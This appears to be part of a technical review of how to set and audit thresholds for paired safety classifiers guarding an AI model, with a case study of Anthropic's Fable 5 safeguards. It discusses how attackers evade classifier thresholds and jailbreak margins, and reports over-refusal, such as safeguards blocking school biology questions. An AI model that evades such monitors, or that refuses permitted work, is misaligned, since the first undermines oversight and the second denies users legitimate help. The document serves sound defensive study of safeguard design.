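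Fitted curves' advantage with few examples is attractive for a bank that has only a few dozen real threats. But the curves failed a formal test of fit in 74% of cases, even though the average discrepancy was small. The bank's thresholds lie in the top 1% of scores on permitted messages, where a curve that fits well on average can still be badly wrong. Permitted messages are plentiful, so it would be safer to count the false positives directly and use a fitted curve only for the rare violations.

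### Three thresholds and 970 prompts

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) is the most direct test of fitting thresholds together on a safety filter. Jev is a model that answers a developer's question, such as whether a prompt is harmful, with a probability. The researchers placed it in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and used 970 prompts. Of these, 520 were harmful requests from AdvBench, which jailbreak researchers often use. The other 450 came from XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as "What is suicide?", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

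The comparison was between a single gate, which has one threshold for the prompt's score, and a tiered gate, which has a lower and an upper threshold, like the first stage of a cascade. When a prompt's score falls between these two thresholds, the language model writes an answer and Jev scores it without seeing the prompt. The system withholds the answer if its score reaches a third threshold.

The researchers generated one answer to each prompt and stored all of Jev's scores for the prompts. They also stored a score for each of the 774 answers that weren't refusals, although the original tiered gate would have reviewed only 79 of them. They could then test any combination of thresholds on the stored scores. They varied all three thresholds in steps of 0.01, trying about half a million combinations, and chose the one with the highest macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and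 safe prompts.

| System | Thresholds | Harmful prompts answered (of 720) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) | Answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | none | 527 | 3 | 0 |
| Single gate | 0.50 | 17 | 27 | 0 |
| Tiered gate, original | 0.30, 0.90, 0.50 | 40 | 10 | 79 |
| Tiered gate, fitted jointly | 0.60, 0.78, 0.43 | 27 | 10 | 28 |

Joint fitting reduced the number of harmful prompts answered from 40 to 27 and left refusals of safe prompts unchanged at 10. It also cut the number of reviews by almost two thirds.

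The original tiered gate did badly because its review of answers stopped fewer harmful answers than a lower gate threshold would have, for the same number of wrong refusals. Without the review, it would be a single gate at 0.90, which answers 47 harmful prompts and refuses 4 safe ones. The review stopped 7 of those 47 answers and wrongly withheld 6 answers to safe prompts. Lowering the gate to 0.765 instead would also have added 6 wrong refusals, but it would have stopped 14 of the 47 answers. The fitted thresholds rely more on the gate and less on the review. They block every prompt that scores 0.78 or more outright, and review answers only in the narrow range below that.

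The study counted a prompt as answered if the user received a response that matched none of the 14 word patterns used to detect refusals. One researcher read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that six were harmless. If the same share held after filtering, about four of the 27 answers would also be harmless, so small differences between settings could come from labeling errors.

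### Comparing at equal budgets

The two original systems in the table can't be ranked, because the single gate answers fewer harmful prompts and the tiered gate refuses fewer safe ones. Either design could look better just because its designer picked a looser or stricter threshold. To compare the designs, the researchers had to fit both to the same allowance of refusals.

| Limit on refusals of safe prompts | Single gate: harmful prompts answered | Tiered gate: harmful prompts answered |
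|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

At 4%, this is 33 prompts against 28, though the finer search above found a combination that answers 27 with the same refusals. A single gate with a better threshold lowers the count from 40 to 33, so about half of the improvement from 40 to 27 doesn't require tiers.

Unequal false-positive budgets can exaggerate the benefit of pairing classifiers even more, since a second classifier nearly always adds false positives. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors under the any-flag rule. One pair combined WildGuard, a general harm classifier, with gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a written policy. With each monitor's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless requests, the pair missed 108 of 344 requests but flagged 1.8% of harmless ones. Raising both thresholds until the pair flagged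 no more than 1% increased the misses to 163. Someone who compared the 108 with one monitor's misses at 1% would credit the second monitor with catches that came from allowing almost twice as many false positives.

In that test, the researchers gave both monitors the same false positive rate so they had only one number to search for, but unequal rates might have led to fewer misses. Averaging each request's rank on the two monitors and putting one threshold on the average did better, reducing the misses to 133. The same method made every pair with Llama Guard 3 worse, because Llama Guard 3's weaker ranking pulled down the better monitor's.

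### The result on new prompts

Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose the thresholds in both comparisons on the same 970 prompts they used to measure the results. A search over half a million combinations can find one that fits chance features of a particular sample. This favours the tiered gate, because it has three thresholds to adjust and the single gate has only one.

As a check, they fitted both designs on 60% of the prompts, allowing at most 10% of safe prompts to be refused, and tested them on the other 40%. Both designs answered 2.8% of the harmful prompts and refused 14% of the safe ones, so the tiered gate no longer had an advantage and both exceeded the 10% limit.

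Neither result is as bad as it looks. The test part contained about 100 safe prompts. If the true refusal rate were exactly 10%, the standard error would be three percentage points, and 14 or more of 100 prompts would be refused about 12% of the time. The thresholds were also fitted on only about 150 safe prompts, which added some error. Still, a search that keeps the best-scoring thresholds within the limit tends to pick ones that did well on the fitting data partly by chance. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), thresholds chosen by their results on a sample exceeded their risk budget in 51.7% of settings. Some methods add a statistical guarantee to address this.

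The designs tied because the search on the fitting data set the tiered gate's lower and upper thresholds to the same value, 0.45. No prompt can fall between them, so the system reviews no answers and becomes a single gate, almost identical to the 0.44 gate it was compared with. The test therefore never measured how three distinct thresholds perform on new prompts. The researchers also ran it only at the 10% limit, where the tiered gate's advantage was already tiny, and not at 4%, where it was larger.

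Bouchard found something similar with far more data. Cascades of two language models clearly beat the best single model on test questions. Allowing three, four or five models, and so more thresholds, cannot lower accuracy on the fitting data, but it did not improve average test accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons. Overfitting explains only part of this, because a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget even when he fitted and measured on the same full sample. A bank should therefore expect to gain most from correcting a badly chosen threshold and much less from adding another one.

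Jev produced all the scores in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's study, for both prompts and answers, and every score measured general harm. The study tests joint fitting but can't show what happens when a general-harm classifier and a domain policy classifier share a budget.

### An experiment on the pairing itself

No published study seems to have fitted the thresholds of a general harm classifier and a domain policy classifier together and tested the result on held-out data, though two recent papers come close.

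*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tests general guards and compliance detectors on regulatory rules and on seven general safety benchmarks. One method in the paper, GradSafe, needs only a few reference examples and no training. It beat every deployed guard at detecting compliance breaches when given sixteen pairs of compliance examples, but did no better than chance with its original safety examples. This is good evidence that a detector needs examples from the domain, but the paper compares the two kinds of detector rather than combining them. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) uses several specialised guardrails in one system, but sends each input to the most suitable one, so a message that contains both a threat and a question about funds could get only one of the two checks it needs.

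A direct test using the bank's assistant would need four sets of text: ordinary customer messages, permitted questions about investments and identity checks, general violations, and breaches of the bank's policy. Kang and colleagues already have finance prompts based on the policies of the US Treasury and of FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers. These cover deliberate wrongdoing but not requests for personal advice, which compliance staff would have to write. Results should be reported separately for each type of breach, because even a good guard performs better on some types than others. In one part of the finance benchmark, LLM Guard's F1 ranged from 63 to 100 across categories.

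Every system in the test would have to stay within the same limit of 1% of permitted messages:

| System | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Each classifier alone | whether the bank needs both |
| Both, with equal false positive rates | the result of setting thresholds without regard to the other classifier |
| Both, with thresholds fitted jointly | the gain from dividing the budget better |
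| Both, with one threshold on a combined score | whether scores near the threshold add information |
| One model that reads both policies | whether the bank needs two models |

The researchers would fit all the thresholds on one part of the data and measure performance on another. They would also have to set the weights for each kind of violation before seeing any results; otherwise, they could choose weights that favour the system they prefer.

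The bell-curve example shows roughly how much data this takes. Its best split missed 24 fewer violations out of 1,000 than an equal split, catching 49 more breaches but 25 fewer threats. In a test with 1,000 violations, chance alone would shift that difference by about nine, so a gain of 24 would probably be visible.

Getting enough permitted messages is harder. In the same example, allowing another 0.1 percentage points of false positives is enough to catch about 13 more violations. With 10,000 permitted messages, the measured difference between the two systems' false positive rates has a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points. That is equivalent to about ten violations, or nearly half of the expected gain. With 100,000 messages, the error is equivalent to about three violations. A test of that size would need 400 times as many permitted messages as Cognetti and Krishnamachari had,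 since they used 250 safe prompts in all, but staff would have to read only the few thousand that the systems flag.

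## Whether fitted thresholds keep to their budget

In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's held-out test, thresholds fitted to refuse at most 10% of safe prompts refused 14%. Such an overshoot can come from chance in the fitting sample or from a change in the messages. A bank can limit the effect of chance with more data and a statistical test, but no amount of old data can rule out a change in the messages it receives.

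### Why the best combination looks too good

Suppose a pair of thresholds has an actual false positive rate of 1.5%, above the bank's 1% limit. On 1,000 permitted messages it flags 15 on average, but it has a 12% chance of flagging ten or fewer and so seeming to meet the limit. If the bank tested ten such pairs, each on its own 1,000 messages, at least one would seem to meet the limit about 71% of the time. The bank actually tests every pair on the same messages, so the results are correlated and the chance is lower. But the search still favours pairs that passed by luck, because the loosest pairs that seem to meet the limit usually catch the most violations.

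*ConformalGuard* (2026) measured how closely thresholds keep to a target false-positive rate in language models that screen emails for phishing. With a target of 1%, thresholds from standard methods missed by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and the one for Claude overshot by 3.0. If 50,000 legitimate emails arrive each day, overshooting by even half a point sends analysts 750 of them instead of 500.

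### How many permitted messages a limit needs

If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n random permitted messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a limit L with 95% confidence, the bank needs enough messages that a system exactly at the limit would pass this test at most 5% of the time:

(1 − L)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For a limit of 1%, n is 299. For 0.05%, it is 5,990. A handy approximation is 3 / L.

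These are minimum numbers, because they assume that the system flags none of the messages. A system with a true rate of 0.5%, well within the 1% limit, would flag none only 22% of the time. Larger samples allow some false positives, and the table shows how many the bank can accept and still support the 1% limit with 95% confidence. The last column uses the earlier bell curves, with the split that gives the fewest misses.

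| Permitted messages tested | Most false positives allowed | As a rate | Monthly misses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0% | |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.40% | 725 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.83% | 641 |
| 100,000 | about 948 | 0.95% | 624 |

At a rate of exactly 1%, the bank would miss 617 violations. Proving the limit with 1,000 messages therefore adds about 108 misses a month, compared with about seven if the bank has 100,000.

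The bank has plenty of ordinary messages, but it may have few on a particular subject. Suppose its staff have labelled 60 permitted questions about investments and the system flags none of them. The bank can then be 95% confident only that the system flags fewer than 4.9% of such questions. If customers ask 90,000 of them a month, the system could be refusing almost 4,400. Examples of violations are even scarcer. If the bank has 30 real threats and the system catches all of them, the bank can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below 9.5%.

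One option is to pool small categories. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does this for AI agents that use software tools. It sorts the fields in a tool call by the role they play and gives each role its own threshold and risk limit, except that high-risk roles with too little data for a separate guarantee share one threshold. A bank could similarly pool its questions about investments, pensions and inheritance. But the guarantee would cover only the average across the three subjects, so the system could still refuse too many questions about one of them.

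### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way to choose one threshold with a guarantee on the average error. The guarantee in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) requires the error to move in only one direction as the threshold changes. False positives meet this condition because raising a threshold never flags additional messages.

The bank scores n permitted messages that it did not use for fitting, called the calibration set. It then picks the lowest threshold t for which

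(k(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where k(t) is the number of those messages that the threshold flags and α is the limit. With 999 messages and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag nine.

The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the next customer's message, which the formula counts as a false positive in advance. If that message comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it falls in the flagged part is at most 1%. With only the six permitted messages that the compliance staff labelled earlier, the lowest rate the formula can guarantee is 1/7, or about 14%.

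The method needs at least 99 messages for a limit of 1% and 1,999 for 0.05%, about a third as many as the earlier calculation. It needs fewer because it guarantees the limit only on average over all the calibration sets the bank might have drawn. With 999 messages and nine flags allowed, about 46% of those sets would give a threshold whose true rate is above 1%, and 5% would give one whose true rate is above about 1.6%.

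*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares this with control at high probability, which uses an upper confidence bound on the error instead of the average. That method gives a stricter threshold and usually needs more data. It suits the bank better, because the bank draws one calibration set and then has to use the resulting threshold.

Conformal risk control doesn't directly apply to a pair of thresholds, because one can go up while the other goes down, but the bank can reduce the pair to one setting. It first fits the split on separate data, then moves both thresholds together. For example, it can raise both by accepting fewer false positives for each extra catch. Under the any-flag rule, raising both thresholds never adds false positives. The bank has to fix this path before it looks at the calibration messages.

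The condition rules out some useful measures, such as the total error of a cascade, which can rise or fall as more messages escalate. The original method can fail badly for such measures. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to them, but the guarantee is looser when adding or removing one example can change the chosen setting a lot. For 10,000 examples and 21 possible thresholds, the paper's most general bound allows an average excess of about 2.3 percentage points, more than twice the bank's budget. The paper gives tighter bounds for some special cases.

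### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for a single direction by running a separate hypothesis test on each combination of thresholds. The null hypothesis is that the combination's true rate of false positives is above the limit. The p-value is the chance of seeing as few false positives as were observed, or fewer, if the rate were exactly at the limit. A small p-value is evidence that the combination keeps within the limit.

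Suppose the bank tests five pairs of thresholds on 5,000 permitted messages. A system at the 1% limit would flag 50 of them on average. The bank accepts a 5% risk of approving any pair that is over the limit.

| Pair | False positives | Observed rate | p-value | Estimated monthly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 0.98% | 0.48 | 619 |
| B | 44 | 0.88% | 0.22 | 634 |
| C | 38 | 0.76% | 0.047 | 652 |
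| D | 33 | 0.66% | 0.0068 | 670 |
| E | 28 | 0.56% | 0.0005 | 689 |

An ordinary search would choose A, which has the fewest misses and an observed rate just under 1%. But a system whose true rate was exactly at the limit would have an observed rate this low almost half the time.

Five tests give five chances of a mistake, so the bank applies the Bonferroni correction. It divides the 5% by five and keeps only pairs with a p-value of 0.01 or less. D and E pass, and the bank chooses D because it misses fewer violations. There is a 95% chance that every approved pair is within the limit, so the bank can choose among them by any measure, even one calculated from the same data.

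Fixed-sequence testing wastes less of the budget. The bank orders the pairs in advance, here from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. E, D and C pass and B fails, so the bank can use C, which misses 18 fewer violations than D.

With all 441 combinations from the earlier grid, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of about 0.0001. To show that it keeps to the budget, a combination could then flag no more than 25 of the 5,000 messages, half of what the bank's budget allows.

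It can reduce this cost by using separate data to discard combinations that are worse than another on every measure, and testing only the rest. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) develops this approach for any number of thresholds. The choice of p-value matters too. One that the paper gives, based on Hoeffding's inequality, is

e^(−2m(α − observed rate)²),

where m is the number of calibration messages. This works for many kinds of error but is very weak at low rates. With a limit of 1%, a system with no false positives at all would need about 15,000 messages to pass at 5%. The exact binomial calculation, which works for yes-or-no errors like the bank's, needs 299.

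*Learn then Test* can also enforce several limits at once. The bank could require at most 1% false positives and at most 50% missed threats, and a combination would have to pass a test for each limit. If no combination passed both, the procedure would return nothing. In an image-recognition experiment with two thresholds and two limits, the allowed chance of breaking a limit was 10%, and one version of the method broke a limit in 10% of trials.

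Both methods allow inaccurate classifiers and uncalibrated scores, but they assume that future messages come from the same source as the calibration messages. *Learn then Test* assumes that the messages are drawn independently from one distribution. Conformal risk control makes a slightly weaker assumption, that the calibration messages and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order.

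### A cascade with a tested threshold

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, applied *Learn then Test* to a safety cascade. A probe reads the activations of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and estimates whether a conversation is high-stakes. The system can also call an expert, a language model that reads the text itself. The stronger of the two experts they tested was Gemma-3-27B.

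Most cascades escalate when the probe is uncertain, but the expert may be wrong about the same cases. Pona and colleagues therefore trained another probe to predict how much the expert would improve the result, measured as

probability the expert gives the correct label − probability the safety probe gives it.

The system calls the expert if this prediction is above a threshold. The researchers either limited the share of inputs that go to the expert and looked for the threshold with the best accuracy, or limited the error rate and looked for the threshold with the fewest expert calls. In both cases the limit is guaranteed to hold with a chosen probability, which was 90% in their experiments. Never calling the expert always meets a limit on expert calls, but there may be no threshold that meets a limit on errors.

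The test data were 1,586 examples from four sets covering online harm, clinical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, and the use of software tools. The researchers split these examples at random 500 times, chose a threshold on one half and measured the result on the other. With the stronger expert and a minimum accuracy of 80%, the results were:

| | With the statistical test | Without it |
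|---|---|---|
| Trials that broke the error limit | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Trials that produced a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average share sent to the expert | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

(The last two rows cover only the trials that produced a threshold.)

Part of the improvement comes from the test sometimes selecting no threshold. Among trials that produced a threshold, 8.5% broke the limit with the test and 44% without it. The main drawback was that the test required more than twice as many expert calls. With the weaker expert and a simpler probe, only 18.4% of trials produced a threshold.

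Expert calls also stayed within their limit as often as required. With the limit set at 30%, the basic version of the test exceeded it in 8.6% of trials with the stronger expert and 6.6% with the weaker one, both within the allowed 10%.

This is good evidence that the statistics work, but the task is much easier than the bank's. An error limit of 20% needs far less data than a false positive limit of 1%, and the sets contain equal numbers of high-stakes and ordinary examples. The cascade also has only one target and one tested threshold, so the experiment can't show how the method performs for a general harm classifier and a domain policy classifier. Most importantly, random splitting ensures that the calibration and test examples come from the same source, whereas real traffic may differ from the calibration data.

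### When new messages differ from the old ones

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* shows what can happen when the source changes. Its classifier flags an email reply that closely resembles the emails the AI assistant has retrieved. For many of the permitted replies, the user had asked the assistant to quote an email or reuse a template.

For each of two language models, Luna and Sol, the study set a threshold just above the fourth-highest score among 192 permitted replies. This allows at most three false positives among those replies, and by the conformal formula it should give an average false positive rate of at most 4/193, or 2.1%. The study then tested each threshold on 192 new permitted replies from the same model.

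| False alarms among 192 permitted replies | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration replies | 0 | 0 |
| New replies | 15 | 69 |
| New replies as a rate | 7.8% | 35.9% |

The study changed both the wording of the users' requests and the format of the emails between the old replies and the new ones, so it can't show which change caused the false alarms. In an earlier test that used the same request wording for old and new replies, the calibrated threshold produced no false alarms on the new ones.

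The 192 calibration replies also came from only 24 request templates, with eight emails for each. If replies to the same template tend to get similar scores, the effective sample may be closer to 24, and zero false alarms in 24 independent examples would only support an upper limit of about 12% on the false-alarm rate. Luna's 7.8% is below that limit, but Sol's 35.9% is far above it. The study deliberately included many difficult replies, so these rates don't predict the rates for real email. They do show that a calibration result with no false alarms can be wrong by a factor of ten or more after an ordinary change in the task.

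The refusal rate can also be lower in production than budgeted. Anthropic set its weapons classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and they refused a smaller share of production traffic.

At the bank, a change in what customers ask could push the false positive rate over budget even if neither classifier got worse. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 8% of the 90,000 permitted questions about investments and 0.3% of other permitted questions, for an overall false positive rate of 1%. If a stock market crash triples the number of investment questions while total traffic stays the same, the rate rises to 2.4%.

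The bank can correct for this kind of change without new labels. It gives each investment question in the calibration set a weight of 3 and every other message a weight of 0.8, then recalculates the thresholds. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that conformal risk control keeps its guarantee with such weights if the bank knows them and the same text would still get the same label. But weighting by subject works only if the messages within each subject haven't changed. If frightened customers ask about investments differently, the old questions are a poor guide at any weight.

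Updating the assistant can cause the same problem for classifiers that check its answers. In the email study, Luna and Sol answered the same kinds of request, and the same classifier, at its default threshold of 0.5, wrongly flagged 70 of Luna's replies and 98 of Sol's. A bank that replaced Luna with Sol could therefore have 40% more false positives, even if the classifier stayed the same. Probes are more vulnerable to this problem because an update can also change the activations they read.

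Adversaries are harder to allow for, because they choose their messages after the bank has set its thresholds. A limit on false positives may still hold, since it depends only on permitted messages, but a guaranteed miss rate doesn't, because it is based on the violations in the calibration set and attackers have an incentive to send different ones. Conformal risk control can account for the worst case within a range of changes to each message, but the bank has to specify that range in advance, and attackers can go outside it.

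*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with detectors that are trained only on safe text and flag whatever looks unusual. On activations from Llama 3 8B, the best detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.937, compared with 0.972 for a probe trained on both safe and unsafe text. Such a detector doesn't depend on a list of known violations, but at the bank it might also flag honest customers with unusual questions.

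### Monitoring and refitting

The bank can continuously measure, without labels, how often each classifier flags a message, how often both do, how many messages escalate and how the scores are distributed. Pona and colleagues' limit on the share of expert calls can also be checked from the inputs alone, but checking their limit on accuracy requires labels.

The total flag rate is also a good substitute for the false positive rate, because correct flags add little to it and never lower it. A low flag rate is good evidence that the bank is within its budget. The single classifier from the first example raises about 363 flags a day. If its false positive rate rose to 1.2%, it would raise about 67 more a day, and the increase should be visible within a few days unless variation between weekdays hides it.

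If the flag rate rises, staff have to read some of the flagged messages to find out whether customers are sending more violations or the classifier is making more mistakes. A few hundred would probably be enough.

Misses are much harder to measure. If the classifiers catch 90% of violations, staff would have to read about 10,000 unflagged messages to find one violation. They can look first at messages just below the thresholds, but this won't reveal violations that score close to zero. They can also run a fixed set of test violations every week. A fall in the share caught would show that a classifier has changed, but a steady share wouldn't show that the classifiers still catch what attackers are sending now.

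When the bank does refit, changing one threshold alone can push the system over the shared budget. Suppose the general classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of permitted messages, the domain classifier wrongly flags 0.7%, and both flag the same 0.2%. The system's false positive rate is 0.5% + 0.7% − 0.2%, or 1%. The domain team then retrains its classifier and sets the new threshold to keep its rate at 0.7%. But the new version no longer flags the messages from scam victims that the general classifier flags, so the overlap falls to 0.05%. The system now wrongly refuses 1.15% of permitted messages, about 1,500 more a month, although neither classifier's own rate has changed.

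A guarantee from *Learn then Test* has the same limitation, because it applies to whole combinations of thresholds. If the bank has approved one pair of thresholds for March and another for April, it can't combine March's general threshold with April's domain threshold without testing that pair too.

Under the any-flag rule, a team can raise its own threshold in an emergency without adding false positives to the system, though this may add misses. Before lowering a threshold or replacing a classifier, the bank should replay recent permitted messages through the whole system.

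Frequent refitting also adds risk. If each monthly refit has a 5% chance of approving thresholds that are over the limit, and the bank uses new calibration messages each time, the chance of at least one mistake in a year is as high as 46%. To keep the yearly risk near 5%, the bank would have to test each month at about 0.4%, which requires more permitted messages or stricter thresholds.

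## How Anthropic set the domain classifiers of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). If any of them flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In its launch post, Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

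Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, only to a small group of vetted partners. The two products therefore differ mainly in their classifiers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a fourth new classifier, for work on building frontier AI models. It also describes the cybersecurity safeguard as a cascade of a probe and a language model, like the one for weapons requests. Anthropic's older, narrower classifiers for chemical and biological weapons still run on Fable 5, as they do on its other recent models. When the broad classifier reroutes a biology question to Opus 4.8 instead of blocking it, those narrower classifiers presumably check it there too and can block it.

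### What "less than 5% of sessions" leaves out

The 5% figure is the share of sessions in which any classifier flagged at least one message. It includes requests that Anthropic meant to catch, so it is not a false positive rate. If every session had ten messages and each message was flagged independently, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of messages. The launch post doesn't break the figure down by classifier.

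As with the bank's questions about investments, the overall flag rate can be low even when the rate in one field is high. If 2% of sessions concern biology or chemistry and the classifier flags 90% of them, this adds only 1.8 percentage points to the overall rate. In Fable 5's case, Anthropic said at launch that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirmed in August that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries.

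The day after Fable 5 launched, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and the system switched to a weaker model. When Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* came out, the same question got a normal answer.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* is an undated web page with no named author, apparently from the first days after the launch. It reports an informal test using the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions. The tester sent each question separately to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43.

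| Subject | Questions blocked (of 15) |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The page's headline figure, a false positive rate of 36%, mostly reflects the choice of subjects. A test with only mathematics would have given 0%, and one with only high-school biology would have given 100%. The tester also emphasizes the higher rate for school biology than for virology, but this is weak evidence that the true rates differ. If they were the same, all four unblocked questions would be in virology about 5% of the time. Similarly, finding no blocks in 15 computer security questions rules out only rates above about 18%.

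The result for school biology is hard to attribute to chance, and it fits what Anthropic said about its design. Anthropic has since retrained the biology classifier, so repeating the test now would measure a different system.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the classifiers' strictness as a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers flag anyway, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. An operator could create such a margin by lowering the threshold or by labelling borderline requests as violations in the training data, but Anthropic doesn't say which it did.

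A wider margin reduces misses and also makes jailbreaks harder. Suppose a harmful request normally scores 0.9. If the threshold is 0.6, an attacker has to find a wording that lowers the score by more than 0.3. If the threshold is 0.3, the wording has to lower it by more than 0.6. Anthropic adds that many jailbreaks unblock only one specific behaviour. With a wide margin, that behaviour may be unlikely to do any harm.

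Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. The company considers the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people, and didn't want to delay the model's other uses until the classifiers were more precise.

Early tests for misses were encouraging. One outside partner sent harmful cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. More than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

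### Four kinds of cybersecurity request

After the model returned in July, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers try to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware, other malware, moving stolen data | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits, security assessments of industrial control systems | block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
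| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | allow |

Fraud and cryptocurrency theft are outside the scope of these classifiers. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities.

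A penetration tester, hired by a company to attack its own systems, may send the same request as a criminal. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The text of a request often doesn't show this, so no threshold on the text can reliably separate the two.

The policy also determines what counts as a false positive. Under the classifier's policy, flagging an authorised penetration tester is correct, even though it prevents no harm. An operator can therefore lower the false positive rate by writing a policy that forbids more, without helping any users.

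One high-risk activity is finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. As those models improve, the same request can move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one. Labelled examples for the high-risk category would therefore go out of date even if users and attackers never changed their behaviour.

### The changes in July

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models because of a report that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cybersecurity classifier.

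Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It gives no figure for the increase.

Anthropic says the technique had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin, which several weaker models could also do. If that is right, the new false positives prevented little direct harm. But the reported bypass had already left every user without the model for almost three weeks, and a bank's severity weights would have to include such losses as well as the harm an attacker could do. Anthropic doesn't describe its decision in these terms.

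### Three ways to get 85% fewer fallbacks

On 7 August, Anthropic updated the biology classifier. Staff rewrote its "constitution", the written rules that separate safeguarded content from permitted content, and described harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

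Fable 5 should now answer most questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology itself, and give doctors more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback model, which is now the newer Claude Opus 5.

An operator can reduce flags by raising the threshold, improving the classifier, or changing the policy. Raising the threshold usually adds misses, while a better classifier can reduce both false flags and misses. A new policy changes which requests count as violations, so the old and new error rates aren't directly comparable. Anthropic changed the policy and the classifier, and its diagram of the update also shows the boundary moving to allow more harmless requests.

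Readers can't tell from the percentage alone how much each change contributed. Suppose users send 10,000 biology requests in a month, of which 9,000 are everyday questions, 950 are professional dual-use requests and 50 are harmful. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Everyday requests flagged | Dual-use requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 8,500 | 950 | 50 | 9,500 |
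| After better training | 425 | 950 | 50 | 1,425 |
| After raising the threshold | 700 | 690 | 35 | 1,425 |

Both changes reduce fallbacks by 85%, but raising the threshold lets through 15 of the 50 harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. That check and the retraining make the second row a better guess than the third. But the main text of the announcement doesn't give false positive or miss rates from before or after the update.

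The remaining rate may still be high after such a large reduction. In the example, the system flags 14% of all biology requests, and nothing has changed for professional researchers.

### Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. The new model's *System Card* (2026) says that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin while it works on the classifiers because the model has stronger cybersecurity skills. Even so, the safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

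Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% reduction in cybersecurity false positives and attributes part of it to a change in policy. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often have to search. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at recognising harmless requests.

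Anthropic published more about classifier errors in cybersecurity than in the biology update. On a set of harmful examples, the share that Fable 5.1's classifiers caught reached the top of the scale. Charts also compare how often several models' safeguards block defensive work. For one chart, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model decide which were purely defensive. For another, it used requests to find vulnerabilities that had been flagged by the probes monitoring its traffic, so the sample may leave out requests those probes miss. Neither chart gives a false positive rate for everything users send.

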